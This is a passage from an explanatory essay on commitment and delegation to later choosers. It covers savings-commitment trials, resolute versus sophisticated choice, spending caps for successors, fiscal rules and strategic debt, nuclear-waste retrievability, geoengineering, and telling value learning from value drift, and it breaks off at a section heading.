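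*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a field trial of commitment over a longer period in the Philippines. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank and offered 710 of them an account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but 202 people (28%) still opened it. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, a difference equal to 81% of their earlier balances.

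Savings varied widely around the average. Half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and the difference from the control group was significant only at the 10% level. Another group received a visit encouraging them to save but no offer of a locked account, and the average gain over that group was not statistically significant. The offer did make people 6.4 percentage points more likely than that group to raise their savings by over a fifth.

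Women who were impatient about immediate rewards but patient about distant ones were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, as Strotz's theory predicts. The effect for men was small and insignificant. Ashraf and colleagues also considered whether women used the account to keep money from their husbands, in which case the later chooser would have been another person. Married women were, if anything, less likely to open one, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. When 110 accounts reached their chosen date, the owners of 109 left the money in place, which suggests that few of the later selves resented the restriction.

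Demand for commitment varies widely. *Temptation and Self Control* (Dean, 2022) lists 21 studies that offered people a way to remove their own options. The share who accepted ranged from 4% to 93% and averaged 45%. In Dean and McNeill's experiment with work contracts, 35% of participants preferred the more flexible menu and only 6% preferred to restrict themselves. Some people may decline to restrict themselves because they don't foresee their own weakness, and others because they are unsure what they will want, which is Kreps's reason for preferring a longer menu. Strotz had earlier suggested that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities keeps people from precommitting more often.

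### When the later self stands by the choice

The dieter who eats the burger will probably wish the next morning that they had eaten the salad, but a person whose values have changed may feel no such regret. Peter Hammond's 1976 paper *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* describes a potential addict deciding whether to try a drug. At first, this person would most like to try it and then stop, next prefer never to start, and least like to become addicted. But trying the drug will change their preferences so that they want to continue.

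To put numbers on this, let never starting be worth 0 by the person's original standard, trying and stopping +10, and addiction −30. The decision tree has two steps. The person first abstains or tries the drug, and anyone who has tried it then stops or continues. Philosophers and economists distinguish three ways of choosing in such a tree:

| Way of choosing | Plan at the start | What happens | Value by the original standard |
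|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Try, then stop | Tries, then continues | −30 |
| Sophisticated | Abstain | Abstains | 0 |
| Resolute | Try, then stop | Tries, then stops | +10 |

Naive choosers pick the best branch of the tree and assume they will follow it. Sophisticated choosers work backwards, which Strotz calls consistent planning. They ask what they would do after trying the drug, remove the branches they would not take, and choose among the rest. Resolute choosers adopt the best plan and then carry it out because they adopted it, even though they would choose differently if starting afresh.

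The option to stop is always available, but it doesn't help the naive chooser. If a person is unsure whether the drug will change them and the probability of addiction is q, trying it is worth 10 − 40q, so trying is a mistake whenever q is above 1/4. If a clinic could guarantee that they would stop, the guarantee would be worth 10 to a sophisticated chooser, but a resolute chooser would not need it because they would stop anyway.

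Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), partly by arguing that resolute people do better, since they get the +10 without paying anyone to enforce the plan. Strotz had taken the opposite view, that it is irrational to obey an old plan merely because it once looked best. McClennen's argument has some force if the later self, who now wants to continue, would still rather have tried and stopped than never have tried at all, because both selves then gain from a policy of keeping such plans. It has much less force if the later self thinks the plan was a mistake from the start.

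People sometimes carry out plans without binding themselves in advance. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, explains willpower as a kind of bargaining between a person's present and future selves. Someone who treats today's drink as a sign of what they will do on every later day has more at stake than one drink. In Toussaert's experiment, nearly all the people whose rankings showed that they expected to resist temptation did so. But in both cases the later self still wants the long-run goal, so an appeal to that goal can work.

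Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who may lose the goal itself. He will inherit vast estates in several years and, as a socialist, means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man who asks as only his later self.

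Parfit contrasts this with the case of a smoker who asks a friend never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction impairs the smoker's judgment. But the older nobleman may be thinking clearly. If his wife still thinks that he cannot release her from the promise, Parfit argues that this is because she made it to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists.

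Whether the young man should close the option depends on why his older self would want to keep the land. His older self might have learned that the peasants would lose it to moneylenders within a year, in which case the young man would want him to keep it. Or he might simply have grown fond of being rich. As with any later chooser, the young man should leave the option open only if, on learning that his older self had revoked the gift, he would expect the revocation to have done more good than harm. The document he signed applies the same way in both cases, but his wife could distinguish between them if he had asked her to use her judgment.

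Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit's reasoning undermines the gift as well. Parfit holds that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. But if the older nobleman is a different self, the young one has signed away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that twenty years would change the wife too, so she may no longer be bound by her own promise, and that the husband keeps many of his memories and traits, so he may keep some power to release her. These objections are serious for anyone who thinks the young man has a right to bind the older one. They do not change the calculation, because an option can have negative value by the young man's standard even if he has no right to close it.

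### Professor Procrastinate

Sophisticated choosers treat their own later choice as a fact to plan around. Many philosophers find this suspicious, since the later choice will be up to the chooser. The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time, so the best course is to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing will prevent him from doing so. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review.

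This tree has the same shape as the addict's. Accepting and writing is best, declining is second best, and accepting without writing is worst. But unlike the addict's values, the professor's need not change. He may agree throughout that he should be writing.

Jackson and Pargetter argue that he ought to decline. On their view, called actualism, what someone ought to do depends on what would actually happen if they did it, and if he accepted, nobody would review the book. They also hold that he ought to accept and write, because that is the best of the longer courses of action open to him. The two verdicts are compatible because the first comes from comparing accepting with declining, given what he would do next, and the second from comparing whole sequences of actions, all of which he is able to carry out.

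Possibilists reply that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. They object that actualism lets people use their own vices as excuses. His only reason for turning the editor down is that he would never write the piece, and that sounds more like a confession than a justification, since he could write it.

This is a fair criticism of the professor but poor advice to him, because if he follows the possibilist recommendation and then procrastinates as predicted, the author gets no review. He can admit that the failure would be his fault and still decline in order to protect the author from it.

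Possibilists are right, however, that he can influence what he is predicting, because deciding firmly to write may make him more likely to write. Suppose the three outcomes are worth +10, 0 and −30, as in the addict's case, and there is an even chance that he would write the review if he accepted casually. Accepting casually is then worth −10. If he could raise the chance to 80% by making a definite plan today, accepting with that plan would be worth +2, and he should do it. Douglas Portmore's "securitism" similarly counts a later act among a person's present options only if they can secure it by what they intend now. So people may treat their own bad choice as fixed to the extent that no decision they can make today would change it. They should be wary of concluding this too quickly, since it can be convenient to believe.

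### When the later chooser is another person

The objection to planning around a bad choice weakens when someone else will make the choice. Suppose the editor asks the professor to recommend a reviewer, and the professor knows that his most brilliant colleague never finishes anything. Recommending someone else is not an evasion, because the professor can't get the colleague's review written through his own resolve. He has to treat the colleague's habits as part of the situation when he decides.

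Resolute choice is also unavailable, since it requires the same person to make the plan and carry it out. Strotz illustrates this with brothers who share an estate. The oldest living brother divides each year's income, and each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. A brother who dislikes what his successor will do can put the estate in an irrevocable trust or give extra to his favourites while he still has the power. He cannot resolve on his successor's behalf, so he has to predict whether his successor will choose to honour his wishes.

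Other people's choices can sometimes be influenced too. The professor could offer to check on his colleague every week, and the older brother could try to persuade his heir. The present chooser should count such efforts among his options, and their value depends on how far they would change the later choice. Groups fall between one person and several. If most of a committee's members will still be there next year, they can resolve to keep to a policy, and it would be evasive for them to plan around their own predicted laziness. If all of them will have left by then, the later choice belongs to other people, as it does for Strotz's older brother.

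The young nobleman also falls between these cases. He will be alive when he receives the land, and a firm resolution might be enough if he expected only a passing temptation. But he expects to stop caring about the reasons for his resolution, so he relies on a legal document and on his wife.

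## How much choice to leave to a successor who wants something different

The young nobleman's document gives away all of his land. He could instead have let his older self keep a house and one farm, which might have satisfied the older man without doing the peasants much harm. A present chooser who distrusts a successor can often find such a compromise by closing part of a range of options and leaving the rest open. Finding the best range to leave open is what economists call the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström first solved in 1977.

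### A cap on a successor who overspends

Suppose the retiring director of a charity must decide how much her successor may spend on a new headquarters. The right amount, s, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 million, and only the successor will learn it. The director wants the amount spent, x, to equal s, and her loss is the squared difference, (x − s)², with both amounts in millions. The successor always wants to spend s + b, where b is a fixed positive amount called the bias, and will spend that much without a limit.

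If the director fixes the amount now, her best choice is 1/2, and her average loss is 1/12. If she leaves the successor free, spending is always too high by b, so she loses b².

She could also let the successor spend anything up to a cap of 1 − b. The successor then still spends s + b whenever s is below 1 − 2b, which costs her b² each time. For higher values of s, the successor spends exactly 1 − b, and the right amount lies anywhere from b below the cap to b above it. Her average loss is

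(1 − 2b)b² + ∫ t² dt (from −b to b) = b² − 2b³ + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias b | Loss if she fixes the amount now | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, full freedom is worse than no freedom, so a director who considered only those two would fix the amount at 1/2. She does much better with a cap of 0.7. Letting the successor choose among amounts up to the cap lowers her loss by 0.029 compared with deciding now. Adding the amounts above 0.7 to the menu would raise her loss by 0.036, so as a group they have negative value. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap falls to 1/2. The successor always spends that much, so the director gains nothing by leaving a choice.

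The cap of 1 − b passes the earlier test for an option that someone else will use. With a bias of 0.3, the cap is 0.7, and the successor spends all of it whenever s is above 0.4. In those cases the right amount averages 0.7, so the director wouldn't change the cap if she learned that the successor had reached it.

She also gains nothing by forbidding amounts in the middle of the range. Suppose she rules out a band of width w below the cap. Successors who wanted an amount inside the band move to its nearer edge, half down and half up. Average overspending is still b, but the extra scatter adds w²/12 to her loss in those cases. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano proved in 1991 that no rule without chance beats the simple cap here. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that this also holds for rules that set the amount partly at random.

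A single unbroken range is not always best. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out when it is, which includes whenever the two parties' preferences are close enough. Melumad and Shibano found that if the bias changes sharply with the state, the best menu can consist of just two amounts, as Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*.

### Why more disagreement need not mean a smaller menu

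In the director's problem, a larger bias always calls for a lower cap. Anesi and Seidmann (2011) show in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that this result depends on the assumption that the right amount can take any value in a range. If it can take only a few values, a slightly more biased successor should usually get a menu shifted upwards but no smaller.

The simplest case has two equally likely right amounts, 0 and 1. With any bias up to 0.5, the director can offer exactly those two amounts and get what she wants every time. When the right amount is 0, the successor would like to spend b, which is at least as close to 0 as to 1. With a bias of 0.6 this stops working, because a successor who wants 0.6 prefers 1 to 0. The director then does best by raising both amounts by 0.1. The successor who wants 0.6 is indifferent between 0.1 and 1.1, and will take 0.1 if the director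 makes it even slightly more attractive. The director loses about 0.01 on average, compared with 0.25 if she fixed the amount at 1/2. With a bias of 0.7 she should offer 0.2 and 1.2. Deciding now is just as good for her only once the bias reaches 1.

The upper amount, 1.1, is more than the director would ever want to spend. She includes it because it is too extravagant to tempt a successor who needs nothing. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work similarly, because a university that makes its deans offer good candidates overly generous terms gives the deans a reason to dismiss weak ones.

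They also show that the present chooser can be better off with a less expert agent. Suppose the right amount can again be anything between 0 and 1, the bias is 0.3, and the successor will learn only whether the right amount is above or below 1/2. The director can offer 0.31 and 0.81. A successor who learns that it is below 1/2 expects it to be 0.25 and wants to spend 0.55, which is slightly closer to 0.31. The director loses about 0.024 on average, less than half of what she loses with a fully informed successor under the best cap. The less informed successor has fewer chances to push the decision upwards. In practice, few people can limit what their successors know, and a successor who can investigate further would undermine the arrangement.

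If finding out takes effort, the director has the opposite problem, because a successor with little discretion has little reason to investigate. Ball and Gao find that when the bias is small, the best menu sets a cap and also excludes amounts around the one an uninformed successor would choose. A successor who doesn't investigate must then settle for an amount they like less, which gives them a reason to investigate. In some of their cases, the present chooser even prefers a slightly biased successor to an unbiased one. An uninformed successor with a small bias favours a different amount from the one the present chooser would pick, so forbidding that amount harms the present chooser less.

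### Spending rules for governments

The director knows her successor's bias exactly, and it is a fixed sum. In other cases the later chooser gives too much weight to one of two goods, and the present chooser cannot tell whether a claimed need is real. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) studied this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* for people who want to limit their own future spending but still be able to meet an unexpected need. They point out that the same mathematics applies to citizens who write a constitution for governments that will overvalue public services.

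Suppose a country has 100 units to divide between public spending g and private consumption c. The citizens value a division at n log g + log c, where n is how much the country needs public services that year. The value of n is either 0.8 or 1.2, and only the government sees which. The citizens want public spending of 44 when need is low and 55 when it is high. The government multiplies the value of private consumption by β, which is below 1, so it wants more public spending than the citizens do in both cases.

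What the constitution should allow depends on β:

- If β is at least 0.82, it should allow only budgets of 44 and 55. A government with low need finds 55 a little too much even by its own standard, so it takes the 44.
- If β is between 0.67 and 0.82, it should still allow two budgets, but both have to be higher than the citizens would like. The larger one has to be big enough to put off a government with low need.
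- If β is 0.67 or less, it should allow a single budget of 50.

The lower threshold is the ratio of the two needs, 0.8/1.2. At that value of β, a government with low need wants to spend 55, which is what the citizens would want if need were high. To tell the two situations apart, the citizens would have to accept too much spending in at least one of them, so they do better to give up flexibility. Flexibility is worth keeping when real needs vary widely compared with the disagreement about them.

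When need can take any value in a range, the best rule again includes a cap. Suppose n is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8. The cap should then be about 56, and governments with a need above 1 will reach it. Their average need is 1.25, and the cap equals what the citizens themselves would choose at that average. The director's cap met the same condition. In the savings version, the cap on spending becomes a minimum amount the person must save, which is how most pension systems work.

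Amador and colleagues proved that the best rule is a cap alone if higher levels of need do not become rare too quickly. With β at 0.8, the probability density must fall by no more than about 6% for each 1% rise in need below the cap. If it falls faster, the best rule also forbids some budgets in the middle of the range, because more governments will then move down to the lower edge of the gap than up to the higher one. The condition is easier to satisfy as β approaches 1, so a simple cap is more likely to be the best rule when the disagreement is mild.

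The version that Amador and colleagues published in 2006 also claimed that with two levels of need, the best rule never involves waste. Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov corrected this in 2013, showing that the best rule may require whoever takes the larger budget to throw part of it away. This can also happen at the highest needs when need varies continuously. The waste helps show whether a government needs the money, since one that doesn't is less willing to accept waste in exchange for a larger budget. The example above needs no waste, but the correction means that the best rule may include a fine or a burdensome procedure.

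A rule can also do more if it lasts. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, suppose that a country with low need this year will probably have low need next year. The best long-term rule then punishes high spending by making next year's limits too loose. This works as a punishment because the government in their model shares the citizens' view of the future and overspends only in the present. If its need is low, it expects loose limits next year to do more harm, so it has more reason to be honest about it now. But when next year comes, everyone would prefer to bring back sensible limits, so the threat works only if nobody can rewrite the rule. A run of years with high need can then leave the country with as much debt as it can carry.

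Even so, countries have adopted such rules quickly. Halac and Yared report that 7 countries had fiscal rules in 1990 and 80 had them in 2009. They note that France and Germany informally abandoned theirs in 2003.

### When every ruler constrains the next

A government that cannot write a lasting rule can still limit its successor by leaving it debt. In *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, Persson and Svensson (1989) consider a conservative government that expects a successor who favours higher public spending. It cuts taxes and borrows, leaving a debt that makes further spending more painful. The successor then spends less than it would have if it had always been in power, but more than the conservatives would have. Their model implies that a left-wing government facing defeat should leave a surplus.

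In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, Alesina and Tabellini (1987) assume that the parties disagree about what to buy, and find that both then tend to borrow. A simplified version without taxes or interest shows why. Suppose the government receives 100 each term, the parties want to spend it on different things, and each values only its own spending, at the square root of the amount. A governing party certain of re-election will spend 100 in each term. If its chance of re-election is one half, it will borrow 60, spend 160 now and leave 40 for the next term. Its expected value is then 12.6 + 3.2 = 15.8, compared with 10 + 5 = 15 for a balanced budget, because half the time its opponents will have to make the cuts.

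Before the first election, when neither party knows who will win, the same behaviour is worth 9.5 to each party, and balanced budgets are worth 10. Both would gain from agreeing then to a rule against borrowing, but whichever party takes office would rather not have the rule. Each government is right, by its own standard, to limit its successor's choices, but when every government does so, both parties do worse than they would under balanced budgets.

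Debt is also a clumsy way to limit a successor, because the successor decides what to cut. Alesina and Tabellini show that if both parties value both kinds of spending to some extent, a successor forced to cut spending may cut mainly what the present government cares about. In that case, the present government should leave a surplus. A deficit is more likely to be the right choice when law or necessity protects a minimum level of each kind of spending, since the successor then has less freedom to choose what to cut.

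Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested Persson and Svensson's model against Alesina and Tabellini's, using data on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections between 1974 and 1994. Right-wing governments that were certain to lose power left 15% more debt than those certain to keep it. The same comparison among left-wing governments showed 11% less debt. This pattern fits Persson and Svensson's model better. Nobody can observe how likely a government thought it was to lose, so Pettersson Lidbom estimated it from how often power had changed hands in each municipality. The result therefore depends on the assumption that places with frequent changes of power don't differ in other ways that affect borrowing. A statistical test gave no sign that they did. However, four earlier studies of American and international data had found no systematic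 evidence that governments use debt this way.

Debt may also affect who the successor is. Huerta and Sánchez argue in *The Political Economy of Public Debt and Electoral Polarization* that debt hurts the left at elections because it leaves less room for the spending programmes the left campaigns on. The right then has a reason to build up debt, though only to the point where more debt would no longer win elections.

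### Buried nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel is dangerous for thousands of years. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste*, most countries have settled on burying it in deep repositories whose safety should not depend on people looking after them. Many are also considering whether to make it easy for later generations to get the waste out.

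The case for easy retrieval is a standard option-value argument. Another NEA report discusses the main reasons: a later generation might find a fault in the repository, want the remaining fuel as a resource, or have a better way of treating the waste, and people may accept a repository more readily if its builders can undo their decision. But other people could reach the waste through the same tunnel as the engineers. One drawback listed in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International is that easy access could encourage irresponsible attempts to retrieve the waste during political or social turmoil, when safeguards and monitoring are no longer in place.

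The timing makes this worse than an ordinary risk of misuse. Responsible engineers are most likely to be in charge when institutions are working well, which is also when a faulty repository is easiest to deal with by other means. When institutions collapse, the tunnel is still there but no longer guarded. A repository also has to outlast any agreement between a state and international inspectors. NEA's *Summary record of the 2nd meeting of the Reversibility and Retrievability project* (2009) notes that international safeguards on nuclear material have no time limit and last as long as such an agreement remains in force.

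A deep, sealed repository lies between an open tunnel and permanent closure, since a determined society could dig it up at great expense. According to NEA's final report of 2011, waste in any repository could potentially be retrieved, so the decision is how much easier to make retrieval. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a responsible successor will want the waste, with a benefit of 100, and a 5% chance that a reckless one will, with a loss of 300 to the present chooser. An open tunnel is worth 10 − 15 = −5. If a seal makes retrieval cost 30, the responsible successor still digs and gains 70. A reckless successor who values the waste at only 20 leaves it alone, so the option is worth 0.1 × 70 = +7.

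The seal works because the responsible successor wants the waste more than the reckless one does. If the reckless one wants plutonium for weapons and values the waste at 50, they will dig too, and the option is worth 7 − 15 = −8, which is less than the open tunnel is worth. The seal also becomes less of a deterrent over time, because most of the radiation that makes spent fuel so hazardous to handle fades within a few centuries, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A reasonable compromise is to keep access easy for the decades in which the builders and their inspectors are still around, when a fault is most likely to need repair by people they trust, and then to seal the repository. Each generation would have to keep to the sealing date, and a state that has come to see the waste as a strategic reserve may not do so.

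### Arming the future with geoengineering

Some scientists want to start serious research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. In 2010 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out and criticized a common argument for this, which he called "arming the future". The argument is that cutting emissions would be the best policy, but governments have not cut them nearly enough. If that continues, a later generation may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Both would be bad, but the catastrophe would be worse. That generation can choose geoengineering only if research begins well beforehand, so it should begin now.

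The argument concentrates on the one situation in which successors would be right to use the technology. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a real emergency, in which using it would be worth +40, and using it at any other time would be worth −20 because of its side effects. If successors always use it in an emergency and use it with probability m when there is none, the option is worth

0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 20m = 8 − 16m.

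The option has negative value if m is above one half. The argument in effect assumes that m is zero, but there are reasons to expect it to be higher. Geoengineering looks cheap compared with cutting emissions, and a government that wants to avoid the cuts can always describe its situation as an emergency.

Gardiner objected partly that people can prepare for a catastrophe in other ways, such as developing clean energy or providing for those who will lose their homes. He also suspected that a generation failing to cut its emissions has a motive to find the argument persuasive. Gregor Betz reconstructed the argument premise by premise in 2012, and one premise it needs is that the research itself does little harm. If the prospect of a technical solution weakens current efforts to cut emissions, that harm is a holding cost. A holding cost of 3 would lower the option's value to 5 − 16m, which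 is negative when m is above about 31%.

In a 2013 economic model by Timo Goeschl, Daniel Heyen and Juan Moreno-Cruz, one generation passes on both the technology and the carbon in the atmosphere to successors who may be too ready to use the technology. The earlier generation can therefore also respond to this bias by leaving less carbon, which gives its successors less reason to use the technology.

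The later chooser may also not be typical of the next generation. In a 2015 paper, the economist Martin Weitzman called geoengineering a "free driver" problem, because it may be so cheap that one country could do it alone. If countries' preferred amounts of cooling range from 0.3 below the present chooser's to 0.3 above it, the average bias is zero. But the country that wants the most cooling can go ahead without asking the others, so the bias that matters is +0.3. Stopping may then be hard, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two, and if nobody replaced them, the warming they had been masking would return quickly. A generation that starts geoengineering therefore leaves the next one with fewer options, as a government does when it runs up debt.

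Policy proposals differ in how much of the range they would close. In 2013, Edward Parson and David Keith proposed a cap: governments would declare a moratorium on large interventions but allow very small experiments. In 2022, Frank Biermann and colleagues called for an international non-use agreement that would rule out deployment, outdoor experiments and public funding for developing the technology. On the figures above, the cap is better if small experiments teach people when geoengineering would be a mistake, and the non-use agreement is better if they mainly make geoengineering look normal. A non-use agreement also has to bind the countries most likely to act alone. If only cautious countries sign, others can still use geoengineering, and the signatories will know less about it than whoever does.

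### Limits, hurdles and better choosers

A limit on the successor's options helps only while it stays in force. In the director's problem with a bias of 0.3, suppose the cap of 0.7 survives with probability r and the successor otherwise spends freely. The director's average loss is then 0.09 − 0.036r. When r is above about 19%, this is less than the 0.083 she would lose by fixing the amount herself, so even an unreliable cap can justify leaving the decision open. This comparison assumes she can fix the amount now, for example by signing the building contract before she leaves, because an instruction to spend exactly 1/2 would be no safer than a cap.

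Limits also have to be set in advance, by someone who knows less than the successor. A supermajority rule or a compulsory delay keeps every option available but makes the risky ones harder to take. In the earlier example, the project was worth +10 or −30, and the later chooser approved it 90% of the time in the good state and 40% in the bad one, so leaving it open was worth −1.5. Now suppose several such choosers must all agree, and each decides independently.

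| Approvals needed | Goes ahead in good state | Goes ahead in bad state | Value of leaving the project open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | −1.5 |
| 2 | 81% | 16% | +1.7 |
| 3 | 73% | 6% | +2.7 |
| 4 | 66% | 3% | +2.9 |
| 5 | 59% | 1% | +2.8 |

Requiring a second approval is enough to make the option worth having, but requiring more than four blocks too many good projects. All of the improvement comes from the approvers' independence. If they share a prejudice and always vote together, the value stays at −1.5 however many there are, and a committee of people who always act would approve everything. Weitzman proposed a supermajority rule for geoengineering, where independence is more plausible than usual because cooling would affect countries differently. The rule works only if the country that wants the most cooling accepts the vote.

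Delay resembles a second approval when different people will hold office at the end of it, or when the same people may have calmed down. It is a good remedy for a passing temptation but does little about a lasting difference in values. Some options also have to be used quickly. If waiting for the second approval loses 30% of the project's benefit in the good state, the value of the two-approval rule drops from 1.7 to 0.4. The loss could be greater in a climate emergency, which is the kind of case that justified keeping the option.

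The remaining approach is to make the later chooser better, by teaching them, selecting them or giving them reasons to behave well. Giving them more facts is not enough, because an opposed chooser can use those facts to do harm. The European Union both limits and tries to improve its members' choices about public finances. *Debt Ceilings With Fiscal Intransparency and Imperfect Electoral Accountability* (Sloof, 2025) describes how members combine numerical ceilings on debt and deficits with independent fiscal institutions meant to tell the public what the government is doing. Better-informed voters can punish a government that overspends, which gives it a reason to act more as they wish, even when it is within the ceiling.

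Successful persuasion can help the retiring director more than any limit on her successor. If she could persuade her successor to halve the bias of 0.3, her loss under full freedom would be only 0.0225, compared with 0.054 under the best cap on an unpersuaded successor. Persuasion alone beats that cap only if it works more than about 53% of the time, but she can use both. If persuasion succeeds, adding a cap of 0.7 leaves her average loss unchanged, because the overspending it prevents exactly offsets the good spending it blocks. If persuasion fails, the cap reduces her loss by 0.036.

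## By whose standard the later choice is judged

The negative option values discussed so far are negative by the present chooser's standard. The retiring director's cap on spending is a gain by her standard and a loss by her successor's. So the case for leaving a decision open because later choosers will use that freedom "as we would endorse" depends heavily on what "endorse" means.

Calling the later choice good could mean that it fits our present preferences, applied to the facts known by then. It could mean that the choice fits our reflected preferences, meaning those we would have after ideal reflection with full information. Or it could mean that the choice is right, whether or not we would ever think so.

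One change of values can be a loss on one of these standards and a gain on another. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him an irreversible commitment to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He would like to accept, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Leaving the decision to his older self has negative value by his present preferences. Its value by his reflected preferences depends on whether he would side with the charities or his children after thinking it through. And if there is a fact about whether strangers in need or his own children have the stronger claim, his older self might be right even if Fernando would never agree.

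The same ambiguity affects public decisions. In *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, Westeren (2025) imagines an unusual cliff that the sea will destroy unless somebody pays to protect it. Few people care much about it now. Later generations might come to love it because tastes have changed, or they might discover that it was valuable all along. Westeren counts these as separate reasons to delay the loss. The second is a reason only for people who think there is value to discover.

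Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, adopt the middle standard because they think most people would rather act on the preferences they would have after idealized reflection than on their present ones. But they add that this reflection differs between people. Some would want to become much smarter and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion, while others would want to keep roughly their present moral intuitions and just learn the facts. Someone with the second ideal will reject many changes that someone with the first would accept, even if the two agree about everything today.

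### Whether there is anything to learn

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, a change of values can be a change of belief about what is right or valuable, so a later chooser can know more about value, just as they can know more about the weather.

Pettigrew illustrates this with Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to have an objective value of 9 or 1, and that a civilian's is worth 5 either way, so both average 5. By 30 she will be 90% confident in one of the two values for a soldier's life, and will value the army at either 8.2 or 1.8. These also average 5, so if she has to decide today, it makes no difference whether she uses her present values or her expected future ones.

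If she could wait until 30, she would enlist only if she then valued the army at 8.2, and otherwise stay a civilian. This plan is worth 6.6 on average, so waiting has an option value of 1.6. Good's result about free information applies here too, with value itself as the unknown.

Now suppose Effie is a subjectivist, who thinks there are no such facts and that her values at 30 will just be different. If she goes by her present preferences and is indifferent between the two lives, whatever her older self picks is worth 5 to her, and she gains nothing by waiting. She can still gain by waiting, without becoming a realist, if she goes by the preferences she would have after reflection and regards the next ten years as the sort of reflection she would want. She is then uncertain about where her own reflection would lead.

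Present preferences, reflected preferences and what is right are fully separate standards only for a realist. A realist can treat reflected preferences as good evidence of what is right, but has to allow that even ideal reflection might miss it. Some philosophers hold that what is right just is what we would want after reflection, which merges the last two standards. Someone who recognizes nothing beyond what people want at a given time can judge only by present preferences, and can't describe any change in basic values as a discovery or a mistake.

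Pettigrew, a subjectivist, doubts that reflection can improve values that are already rational, and asks whose standard we would use to judge the improvement. Appealing to what people want to want doesn't settle this, because those desires change too. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) makes the same point about life-changing decisions, which may alter even people's higher-order preferences. This is a good objection to assuming that more reflection is always better. But some changes are improvements by both the earlier and the later standard. If Fernando wants to give to a charity only because he has misread its accounts, his earlier and later selves can agree that correcting the error helps.

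### The symmetry objection

In March 1861 the US Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery where it existed. Its supporters hoped to keep the slave states in the Union, and too few states ratified it. But a slaveholder could have defended it with the argument for closing options:

1. If later choosers will probably use an option in ways that are bad enough by the present chooser's standard, it has negative value by that standard.
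2. People have good reason to close an option that has negative value by their own standard.
3. In 1861, slaveholders could foresee that later Americans might use the power of amendment to abolish slavery, which was very bad by the slaveholders' standard.
4. So slaveholders had good reason to close that option.
5. But they had no good reason to make slavery permanent.

The last two lines contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false. The first is arithmetic and the third is hard to dispute as history, so the premise to reject is the second or the fifth.

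Someone who judges by present preferences can reject the fifth. On this view, the slaveholders had good reason by their standard to bind us, and we have good reason by ours to be glad they failed. The view is consistent, but few people will be happy with it, since it makes our reasons for binding our descendants exactly the same kind as the slaveholders' reasons for binding us.

Either of the other two standards can repair the second premise and save the argument for closing some options. If people have good reason to close an option only when it has negative value by their reflected preferences, the slaveholders may have had no good reason to close off abolition, because full information would have included what it was like to be a slave. If the standard is what is in fact right, they were wrong about the value of abolition. But anyone who uses the repaired argument now needs evidence that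 they are not in the slaveholders' position. Feeling certain isn't enough, because many slaveholders felt certain too.

The reply to the symmetry objection is therefore conditional. An argument for closing an option because values will change is only as strong as the evidence that the change will be value drift rather than learning. Value drift is a change that the earlier holder would not endorse even on reflection.

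The project worth +10 or −30 shows how much evidence this takes. Leaving it open to a later chooser who always goes ahead was worth −10. Now suppose there is a probability q that this chooser has learned something we have missed, namely that the project is worth +10 in both states. Perhaps the −30 came from a moral belief that we would drop if we understood the matter better. Leaving the project open is then worth

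10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

which breaks even at q = 1/2. The break-even chance of an informed ally was higher, at 2/3, because such an ally gains only 5 on average, whereas the project gains 10 if the later chooser has learned that it is always good. For someone who judges strictly by present preferences, q is irrelevant and the value stays at −10.

This later chooser goes ahead in any case, so leaving the project open is worth the same as starting it today. The calculation shows when closing it would be a mistake, but gives no reason to wait unless waiting lets somebody tell learning from drift.

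### Telling learning from drift

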